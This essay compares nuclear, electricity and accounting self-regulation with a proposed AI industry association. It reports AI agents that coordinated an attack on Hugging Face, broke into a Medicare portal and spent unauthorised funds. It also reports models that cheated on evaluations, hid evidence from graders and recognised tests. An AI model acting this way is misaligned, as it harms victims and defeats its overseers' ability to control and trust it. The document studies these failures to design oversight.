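On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

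That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, titled his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the utilities believed that another meltdown at any plant could end nuclear power in the whole country. That belief gave each utility a stake in how the others ran their reactors, as did a federal law that makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation after a serious accident at anyone's plant.

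Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. It is not quite a supervised association, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, neither approves INPO's standards nor hears appeals from its decisions.

About every two years INPO sends a team to observe each plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes people who run reactors at other utilities and are on loan to INPO. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Between visits the plants report equipment failures and mistakes. INPO's analysts warn every member about the ones that could happen elsewhere, and the next team checks whether the plant acted on the warnings. INPO also directs an academy that coordinates training across all US nuclear utilities, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

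Much of INPO's expertise comes from its loaned staff, but the NRC has reactor engineers as well. INPO's main advantage is that its inspectors may comment on more than violations, which are what NRC inspectors look for. An INPO team can tell a manager that his plant is mediocre even if it breaks no rules.

A poor rating has consequences even though the public never hears of it. Rees describes an annual meeting where chief executives saw one another's ratings, which humiliated those at the bottom. The utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell a great deal over the next two decades, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

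### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, and called the problems "longstanding". The finding appears in *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. Rees recounts how INPO kept pressing the company's executives, with little result.

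On March 31, 1987, more than two years after that evaluation, the NRC ordered both of the plant's working reactors to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on duty, and the NRC later fined dozens of them. INPO then called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry" in an unusually harsh report. The report became public, and the utility's president resigned on February 3, 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert.

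INPO therefore knew a good deal but could do little with it. Management ignored poor evaluations, peer pressure and private warnings, and the company changed only after a government agency closed the plant. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on having the NRC as a government backstop.

The government also had evidence of a problem at Peach Bottom. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls there but charged no violation. He may have thought it was an isolated lapse. An official who had both his observation and INPO's evaluation would have had more reason to see a pattern.

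### Secrecy and candour

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. An engineer who admits to a near miss doesn't want to read about it in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The argument is sensible, but nobody has run a version of INPO with open files for comparison, so we can only guess how much confidentiality helps.

Keeping the ratings confidential harms people outside the industry. Unless someone leaks the rating, a family living near a plant rated 4 cannot find it out, and neither can the state officials who plan evacuations. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC to release reports on plant events that INPO had given it in confidence. The full D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), holding that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily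 if the company would not normally release it to the public. The judges worried that companies would otherwise stop volunteering such information.

So INPO does give information to the state, on condition that the state does not pass it on. INPO and the NRC also cooperate closely in other ways, such as jointly preparing the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its reactor safety under an international treaty. A general account like this is useful, but it cannot replace information about which plants are bad.

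INPO also knows less about companies at the edge of its membership. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that INPO has had little communication with some of the new reactor vendors, many of which are designing very small reactors. An AI association would have the same trouble with a start-up that reached the frontier quickly.

### What AI developers already share

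AI developers have a modest version of INPO's event reports. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three categories of safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes them. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to steal a model or tamper with it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

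The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the Forum's members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Members may use what they receive only for purposes such as improving their own tests, safeguards and incident plans. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also from the Forum, lists nine permitted uses, and checking whether another member keeps its promises is not one of them. An association that wanted to discipline members could not use this channel unless they agreed to very different terms.

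The agreement also covers attacks on models in more detail than accidents involving them. If a member discovered that its own AI agents had broken into someone else's server, it could share what the incident showed about the model's abilities without disclosing when its staff first noticed.

The Forum has no settled way to tell governments what it learns, though it is exploring one. Its paper warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. It proposes reserving formal reports for clearly defined incidents and using voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. This is INPO's case for secrecy, and it deserves some weight. But the proposal to keep reporting of most warning signs voluntary comes from the companies that would have to report them.

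### The attack on Hugging Face

The Forum published that paper on May 12, 2026. On the same day an OpenAI agent, a model that works through a task with little human direction, left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents answered with their own notes, and the store became a message board, which OpenAI had never intended.

In July, during a test of hacking ability, agents used a new board of this kind to plan an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were mainly looking for clues about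 how the test was scored.

In its own technical report, OpenAI gives the dates on which its staff saw warning signs:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
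| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package store, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the hacking tests on a rebuilt store |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who did it |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

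OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, but the managers responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating. On July 17 the company even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

An association that received those warnings could have asked why the tests were resuming and alerted the other developers. But it would have received them only under a rule that left staff little discretion, because the people who judged on June 27 that the test could continue would probably have judged there was nothing to report. A workable rule would name an event anyone can recognise, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be sealed. The Forum's preferred definitions, tied to thresholds or categories of harm, might not have covered any of the three, since no outsider was yet known to have suffered harm.

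OpenAI was much quicker to report a software flaw. On July 6, the day after it found the package store compromised, it reported the flaw to JFrog, the store's maker. Software companies have long had customs for disclosing flaws to one another, but OpenAI conceded in September that no such standards existed for agents, writing that it was "past time for us to define standards", as Gizmodo reported.

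### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate at its offices for six days. It had planned on two days, but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and reconstructed how the agents organised themselves, divided up the work and tried to hide evidence from the scoring system.

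Three outsiders learned a great deal in six days once they had the files, which weakens the claim that only an industry body can have the right experts. But they relied heavily on AI to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. More time, more staff and a right to choose the questions would have helped.

OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how the company had handled its investigation. So METR could not check independently who at OpenAI had known what, and when. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

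METR's investigators also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. INPO inspectors face less of this pressure because a plant cannot easily refuse the next visit. An association with compulsory access would have the same advantage.

### The Medicare portal

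On June 19 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

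While reviewing billions of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at least 29 days later. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after that, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

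An association could do most about the 29 days. It could set a deadline for telling victims and keep a list of officials to call, which would have been better than the inbox. The first 54 days are harder because OpenAI didn't know either, so it could not have reported anything. An association would have to inspect how developers monitor their agents and how long they keep the records, much as INPO visits plants instead of waiting for reports.

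Other cases suggest that such gaps were common. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four new that week dated from June, but OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, an agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, and the automated grader marked some of its answers correct. An inspector who looked only at the grader's scores would also have missed this incident.

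Outsiders sometimes reported incidents before the developer did. In September, independent researchers used the edit history of a dormant German wiki for software developers to reconstruct about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted the day after they reported the posts that it had not disclosed the episode. It had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines did not cover this kind of event. An association would therefore benefit from taking reports from victims and researchers too, since agents that act on the open internet leave traces there.

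### What rivals would still hide

OpenAI has published more about its failures than most companies would, so the length of its list is poor evidence that it is the worst offender. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted developers to log them systematically, with independent investigation of the most serious. Its Hugging Face report also mentions improvised message boards among other companies' agents. An association could add most to what any single developer knows by sharing incidents like these among its members. If one company's agents start leaving each other notes, its rivals need to hear about it soon, as the crew at Three Mile Island needed to hear about the valve in Ohio.

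In the 1980s most utilities had a monopoly in their own territory, so INPO's members lost nothing by sharing maintenance techniques. AI developers sell to the same customers, and OpenAI's edits to the METR report give some idea of what they would keep secret. OpenAI withheld some figures, and details of how the main model in the attack was trained and used, as intellectual property. It also limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report had more than a hundred.

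A developer with those worries would not want a Google engineer on loan to the association reading its transcripts. The association would need permanent inspectors, probably with a waiting period before they could join a competitor, and would lose some of the fresh expertise that INPO gets from loaned employees. Warnings to other members would have to describe the failure without revealing the training method behind it. This will sometimes be impossible, because the method may be the cause.

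AI developers also depend less clearly on one another's safety than nuclear utilities did. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models in June, Anthropic's rivals could hope to pick up its customers. A disaster might turn the public against all AI developers, as another meltdown would have turned it against every utility, but a smaller accident at one developer may help its competitors. Members would have less reason to disclose safety problems to one another than the utilities had, so the association would have to rely more on inspections and on penalties for failing to disclose.

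An association could keep near misses confidential, as INPO does, and still require members to tell a victim within days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats who receives a report, whether the reporter stays anonymous and what happens afterwards as separate choices. The Forum objects that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. That is true of full explanations, but a first warning needs much less information, and OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

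The supervisor would need a right to open the association's files, including the confidential ones. Without it, the supervisor could see only a small part of a problem, like the NRC inspector who found one dozing operator. Foreign governments would need a separate provision for notifying them, because an American statute could require that every report go promptly to an American supervisor and still leave a foreign agency such as Services Australia waiting to be told.

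## Writing safety standards and testing models

Once an association learns of a danger, it needs a rule to address it and a way to check that members comply. American electricity companies have written binding rules under a government supervisor for almost twenty years, but the process is slower than supporters of an AI association tend to assume. Checking compliance is harder for AI than for electricity because an AI model, unlike a power line, may behave differently when it is being tested.

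### Rules for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that keep the high-voltage grid running, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. NERC dates from 1968, three years after a large blackout in the Northeast, and for decades nobody had to obey its rules. The system relied on peer pressure and on the fact that one utility's fault can black out its neighbours, as First and Faugust (2025) explain in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*. (Both are lawyers at FERC, so theirs is the supervisor's view of the history.)

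By the late 1990s utilities were starting to compete, and NERC no longer trusted peer pressure to make them follow its rules. It drafted a law that would make the rules binding, borrowed much of the design from the self-regulators in finance, and won support from a broad coalition of industry groups. Several bills included the text, but Congress passed none of them.

On August 14, 2003, more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of about $10 billion. Trees had grown into power lines, and badly trained operators with poor monitoring tools had not understood what was happening. Investigators found that utilities had broken NERC's voluntary standards and that this had contributed directly to the blackout. In 2005 Congress passed NERC's draft law almost word for word. It could do so because the draft was ready, but this also meant that the industry had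 largely written the law that regulates it.

That law gives FERC less power than the SEC has over FINRA. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject by a deadline. It can't write the standard itself, and it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

FERC pushed for stronger standards within these limits. When NERC submitted its first 107 standards, FERC approved 83 and asked for more information about the rest. In the same order, it told NERC to improve 56 of the approved standards and gave more than 330 instructions for doing so. The weak versions took effect while NERC worked on better ones. FERC has mostly followed this approach since, and has sent back only three standards. An AI supervisor would probably want to do the same, since even a mediocre testing rule is useful during the year it takes to write a better one.

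### Voting on the rules

Volunteers from the companies draft most NERC standards, and then the industry votes. Companies and other interested parties register in ten segments, which include transmission owners, generators and small consumers. For a standard to pass, at least 75 percent of those who joined its ballot pool must respond, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour. If the vote fails, the drafters usually revise the text and hold another, a process that NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) describes as repetitive. Some members vote no because they haven't read the proposal.

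In 2007 NERC expected to finish most standards in 12 months and complicated ones in 15. By 2010 the average was 21.7 months, and NERC had dealt with only about 15 percent of the instructions in FERC's first big order. FERC pointed out that year that slightly more than a third of the voters could block a standard FERC had ordered. It made NERC adopt a rule that lets NERC's board step in when voting fails. The board first used this power in 2024, after a standard for solar farms, wind farms and batteries failed several votes, and used it again in January 2025 for a cold weather standard.

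NERC's worst failure as a regulator was its handling of cold weather. After a freeze in the Southwest in 2011, NERC began work on a standard, but in 2013 one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority. NERC dropped the project and relied on guidelines and training. A report found that as of 2019 a third of the power plant owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter. In February 2021 a freeze in Texas forced the largest deliberate power cut in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first binding cold-weather standards four months later.

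A later version let plant owners exempt themselves for technical, commercial or operational reasons. FERC approved it in 2023 but ordered NERC to define those reasons and name someone to review each exemption. AI developers would have strong reasons to ask for a similar exemption, since almost any safety test is commercially inconvenient just before a launch.

The penalties are small compared with the damage a blackout can do. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout, one of the largest penalties under the law. In 2019 NERC fined a company $10 million for nearly 130 violations of its cybersecurity standards, according to SecurityWeek. E&E News reported in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* that this was more than triple the previous record for security violations. NERC's public notice did not name the company, but journalists identified it as Duke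 Energy.

NERC can still claim some success. Trees have caused outages since 2005, but none of those outages has spread across the grid as the 2003 blackout did. First and Faugust admit that this could be due to the standards or to "sheer luck".

### Whether industry drafts faster

Thomas calls speed a key advantage of a supervised association, because insiders can write rules faster and more expertly than an agency. The record is mixed:

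| Rules | Who drafted them | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's first crypto-asset rules (2018) | The exchanges' association | About 7 months from the association's founding |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Independent chairs | Just over 9 months |
| NERC standards (average in 2010) | Industry volunteers, then an industry vote | 21.7 months, before FERC's review |
| FINRA's Rule 4111 (2021) | FINRA, with SEC approval | Almost 27 months from draft to approval |
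| EU standards for high-risk AI | Committees of two private standards bodies | Requested in May 2023; missed an April 2025 deadline |

The two European cases are especially useful because both come from the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and a company that follows the official technical standards is presumed to meet those duties. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to write the standards. Their committees work by consensus, and industry experts make up much of the membership. When the standards were late, the Commission proposed delaying the duties, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the duties will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI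 Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

The Commission organised the code of practice for general-purpose models differently. It appointed independent experts as chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, and let them decide what went into the text. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, commented on successive drafts. The chairs finished in July 2025, about two months late but before the legal duties for these models began in August. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

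The code was also quick to write because it left a hard problem to the companies. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the Commission. Electricity companies couldn't do this, because a grid on which each utility chose its own safety margins would be only as reliable as the utility with the weakest margins.

The faster bodies had few drafters and a deadline they could not easily ignore. Industry experts wrote both the fastest and the slowest rules in the table, so their involvement seems to matter less for speed. Having few frontier developers would help, but it would also give each vote more weight. Under NERC's two-thirds rule, five companies could block a standard in an association of twelve with equal votes. Thomas avoids this problem by having technical staff draft the rules and a board with an independent majority approve them.

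The Cato Institute predicts that federal supervision will gradually remove any speed advantage an association has. NERC's experience supports this only in part. The 21.7 months came before FERC's review, so most of the delay came from the industry's own process. But FERC had given NERC hundreds of instructions at once, and companies complained that their best engineers had no time for their regular jobs.

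Thomas also expects an association without outside pressure to write one adequate set of rules and then stop. Something similar happened at NERC. After it had dealt with most of FERC's instructions, NERC and the industry argued for a "steady state" with fewer new projects, so that companies could get used to the existing rules. FERC approved removing dozens of requirements as redundant or of little use. Removing those requirements was sensible, but AI testing rules would go out of date much sooner than rules about trees near power lines.

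NERC is now overhauling its process instead of making small repairs. In February 2026 its board accepted a plan to review proposals twice a year, settle technical disputes earlier, and replace the large voting pools with a standing body of about 24 people, as Curry describes in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*. Some utilities worry that rushed standards will soon need rewriting. Mitchell reports in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that NERC is already carrying out the plan. The task force behind it also considered having AI write first drafts for people to review. An AI industry association might do the same, but it would have to decide whether one member's model should draft rules for the others.

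### How a pre-deployment test works

An association may want to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help. In a common test, the model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network, by exploiting a security flaw or taking apart a program. The rules specify which machines it may attack.

Testers need access to both the version of the model that customers will use and one without safeguards, because a user or someone who steals the model might get around the safeguards. They also need to read the model's reasoning, the text it writes while it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, did not have full access to this text for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of one of its analyses.

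The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Testers write better prompts, supply hacking tools, allow more time and try again. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, and criminals may be more patient than the testers. Inviting the public is one way to get more attempts. In a contest that AISI and the security company Gray Swan (2025) held over about a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do things they should refuse to do. About 62,000 succeeded, and the prizes totaled only $171,800.

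The testers then compare the results with a threshold. A model above the threshold might need stronger safeguards, more tests or a delay. At present the developer decides what to do. Under state supervision, the association would recommend a response and the supervisor would make the final decision.

The test has to be repeated when the model changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. It recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. An association would have to decide which changes require a new test. Testing after every small update would be impossible, but a developer could make a model much more capable through a series of updates that each looked minor.

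Staff would be the largest regular cost. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year per engineer, fifty engineers would cost $50 million. Computing looks cheaper. If testers gave a model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt used five million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), the test would use five billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $50,000, not including repeat tests with better prompts or the use of another model to check the transcripts.

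The secure facilities are harder to buy. Testers who work on cyberattacks and pathogens would need security clearances, which Thomas notes foreign nationals can't obtain. This would rule out many of the engineers an association would otherwise want to hire. The test environment must also be secure against the model. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against weaker defences.

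### Cheating and recognising tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task or going outside its limits to take a shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the test, and probed the scoring software for the answer. Every model AISI examined for this behaviour tried to cheat at least some of the time.

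Asking models afterwards was a poor way to detect cheating, because they often failed to mention what they had done and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Reading their reasoning was not reliable either. Many cheated without discussing it, and a few considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI had to use a second model to look for cheating, and its staff also check transcripts by hand before publishing any result. These checks slow testing and can still miss cheating.

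METR had similar trouble when cheating seriously affected its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. In five incidents on the full list, agents took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught them all.

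The models that AISI tested differed widely in how they cheated. They often tried several methods across an evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single run. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. An association would therefore have to check each model separately. It could also publish the results, which would give developers a reason to train their models not to cheat, though AISI warns that such training may not be easy.

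The effect of cheating depends on what the test measures. A model that steals the answer to a hacking test looks more capable than it is, which may cause an unnecessary delay that is annoying for the developer but not dangerous. A model that behaves well because it has worked out that it is in a test can look safer than it is, which may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise tests, which makes any improvement in test results hard to interpret. Suppose a new model attacks outside systems less often than its predecessor in the same scenario, but also says more often that it is being tested. It might be better behaved or better at spotting tests, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which. An association could reduce the uncertainty by comparing test results with records of how the same model behaves in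 ordinary use, but only after people have started using it.

### Models that never go on sale

OpenAI was testing its agents, not selling them, when about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that applies only before a public release would have missed them. Thomas and *Frontier AI Auditing* both call for oversight to cover models that a company uses only internally.

A rule for testing internal models can't depend on a launch date, because these models don't have one. Staff may begin using a model during training, and it may change every week. A workable rule could depend on what the developer lets the model do. The first test might come before the model can reach the internet, and a stricter one before it can edit the company's code or run for days without supervision. Testers would probably have to work on the company's premises, since developers would not want to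 send their best unreleased models to an association that also serves their competitors.

### Where pass marks come from

Nobody can yet say with much confidence what score should stop a release, partly for statistical reasons. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 100 attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it succeeds less than about 3 percent of the time, and a criminal can try far more than 100 times. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, about 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded. With that chance on each try, a person would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

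It is also unclear how a test score relates to harm. A model that answers virology questions well may be no help in a laboratory, where practical skill matters more. A better study would give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then have both attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Even this study would measure only how much the model helps. How much help is too much is a political judgment, and the supervisor should probably make it.

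NERC had a milder version of this problem with its rules on vegetation near power lines. In 2013 FERC approved a revised standard and ordered NERC to carry out tests and report the data. The standard took effect before all the evidence was in. An AI association could likewise set provisional pass marks, with a date by which it must justify or change them. Until then the marks should be cautious, because one that is too generous could allow an irreversible accident.

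### External auditors

Testing a model shows little about the company around it, such as whether managers listen to safety staff or whether a thief could copy the model. External auditors would also examine the company, checking its claims against its records, and its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (several of whose contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies) lists what auditors would need access to, including the model's internal workings, training processes, governance records and staff.

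It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge particular systems. This would be the minimum for all frontier AI. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the risks of the whole organisation. It proposes that the leading developers reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

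Government testers have no firm right to the access that even the second level requires. In August 2024, the predecessor of CAISI, the American testing office, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release. AISI also depends on the companies' cooperation. Both institutes have learned useful things this way, but a developer can give them less time or hide the model's reasoning without breaking any law. An association could make access a condition of membership.

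The six companies in the White House accord have until December 31 to hire external auditors, whom they will presumably choose and pay themselves, as companies have long done with financial auditors. Before 2002 American accounting firms reviewed one another under a programme run by their professional association. Deloitte gave its rival Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, a clean review within weeks of Enron's collapse. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit overseen by the SEC that inspects the auditors of listed companies.

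PCAOB inspectors still find many deficient audits. In 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on at least one important point. The rates for the four largest firms were 26 and 20 percent. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The rates do not show how many deficiencies arise because clients pay their auditors, since there are no comparable audits that someone else paid for.

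Even so, one audit in five is a high failure rate for the largest firms in a profession with detailed standards and a government-backed inspector, and AI auditors have neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would certify auditors, but its first members would be Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies the auditors would inspect.

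## Finding and punishing violations

A failed test or a critical audit changes a developer's behavior only if ignoring it leaves the developer worse off. According to economists, this requires the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. For a frontier developer, that gain can be so large that ordinary fines hardly matter.

Suppose a developer could gain $500 million by skipping the last three weeks of required testing and releasing its model early. The association has a 30 percent chance of finding out, and the fine is $1 million for each of the 21 days. The expected fine is 30 percent of $21 million, or $6.3 million, so cheating leaves the developer almost $494 million better off on average. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed about $1.67 billion, or nearly $80 million a day.

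A $21 million fine would be too small to deter a violation even if detection were certain. Better detection would reduce the size of the fine needed, but at a 90 percent chance of detection it would still be about $556 million. That is more than seven times what FINRA collected in fines from all its members in 2025, and NERC's record fine for security violations was $10 million.

Suspending the model is a better penalty because the developer loses more when the model is more valuable. If the developer loses as much from a week off the market as it gained from a week's head start, a ten-week suspension costs it as much as the $1.67 billion fine. But a suspension would also hurt customers who had built products on the model, and they would complain loudly.

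The power to block a release avoids most of this. If a frontier model can't be sold without a certificate, a developer that skips the tests can't legally sell its model, and an uncertified launch is too public to hide. Regulators would still need inspections and fines for whatever a launch doesn't reveal, such as doctored test results or a model that only the company's own staff use.

The example leaves out lawsuits, resignations and bad publicity, which also deter companies. It also treats a company as a single calculating person, though an executive who could lose a licence or go to jail may be more careful than shareholders want.

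### Why an association enforces just enough

If an association that works for its members chooses the fines and the number of inspections, it may set both low. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) works out what such an association would do.

In one theory of self-regulation, a client pays an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. The client can't see how well it did, so a dishonest agent can report a bad result and keep the difference. Clients can deter this by threatening a penalty or by offering a success fee large enough that lying isn't worth it. The penalty is cheaper for them, but it works only if somebody investigates. An association that wants to maximise its members' income therefore investigates rarely, so clients have to pay the larger fee. The main limit on this is that some clients will take their money elsewhere if fees get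 too high.

The government can change this. It sees how often the association investigates and then decides whether to add investigations of its own. These cost more, because officials know less about the industry, and the clients end up paying for them. The association would rather avoid them, and can do so by investigating exactly as often as the government would if it were acting alone, because officials then have no reason to add more.

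*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) turns the theory into a laboratory game with numerical payoffs. In the main version, an association without government oversight investigates 32 percent of the bad results that agents report. It earns 17 points, and the clients get 7. A government acting alone would investigate 67 percent. If the association stays at 32 percent, the government steps in and the association's earnings fall to 10. If it goes up to 67 percent, the government stays out, the association earns 11 and the clients get 13. The association therefore chooses 67 percent, because this earns it one point more than letting the government step in.

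The association's enforcement is therefore only as good as the government's alternative. Without a government that will act, the association goes back to 32 percent and the clients back to 7 points. A weaker backstop has a smaller effect. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the cost of a government investigation from 40 to 55, the rate the association had to match fell from 67 percent to 54. A supervisor that lacks engineers, or needs a developer's permission to examine a model, is in much the same position as a government whose investigations are very expensive, even if it has all the SEC's statutory powers.

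To test whether people behave this way, the two researchers had 168 participants in Prague play the association or the government over ten rounds. At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically made the choices the theory predicts. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent did, compared with the 11 percent expected by chance. The government players responded sensibly almost from the start, while the association players took longer to learn to anticipate them. These results support the theory, but the players could see the payoffs, whereas a real supervisor may not know how often an association investigates, let alone which violations it ignores.

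The theory fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that the people harmed are clients, who can leave, but people who catch an engineered disease may never have been customers of the AI developer. An AI association would therefore face even less pressure from the people at risk. The theory also treats the association as one body pursuing its members' joint income, but AI developers are fierce rivals. Thomas expects this rivalry to help, since each rule burdens some developers more than others and somebody will always gain from enforcing it. That is plausible for a rule that is unusually expensive for one company, but less so for a long test before every release, which all developers would like to shorten.

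Besides relying on rivalry, Thomas would give the association a legal duty to enforce its rules, let the supervisor punish it for neglecting that duty, and let the supervisor proceed directly against a member. The last power is closest to the threat in the theory. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no supervisor, so by this reasoning it would enforce its rules about as much as its members found convenient.

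An association's investigations could even make customers less careful. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that these investigations can displace the penalty of a bad reputation, which benefits members at their customers' expense. A bank that saw the Standards Authority's seal on a model might skip its own checks, even if the seal was unreliable.

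### Responsible Care and the missing iron fist

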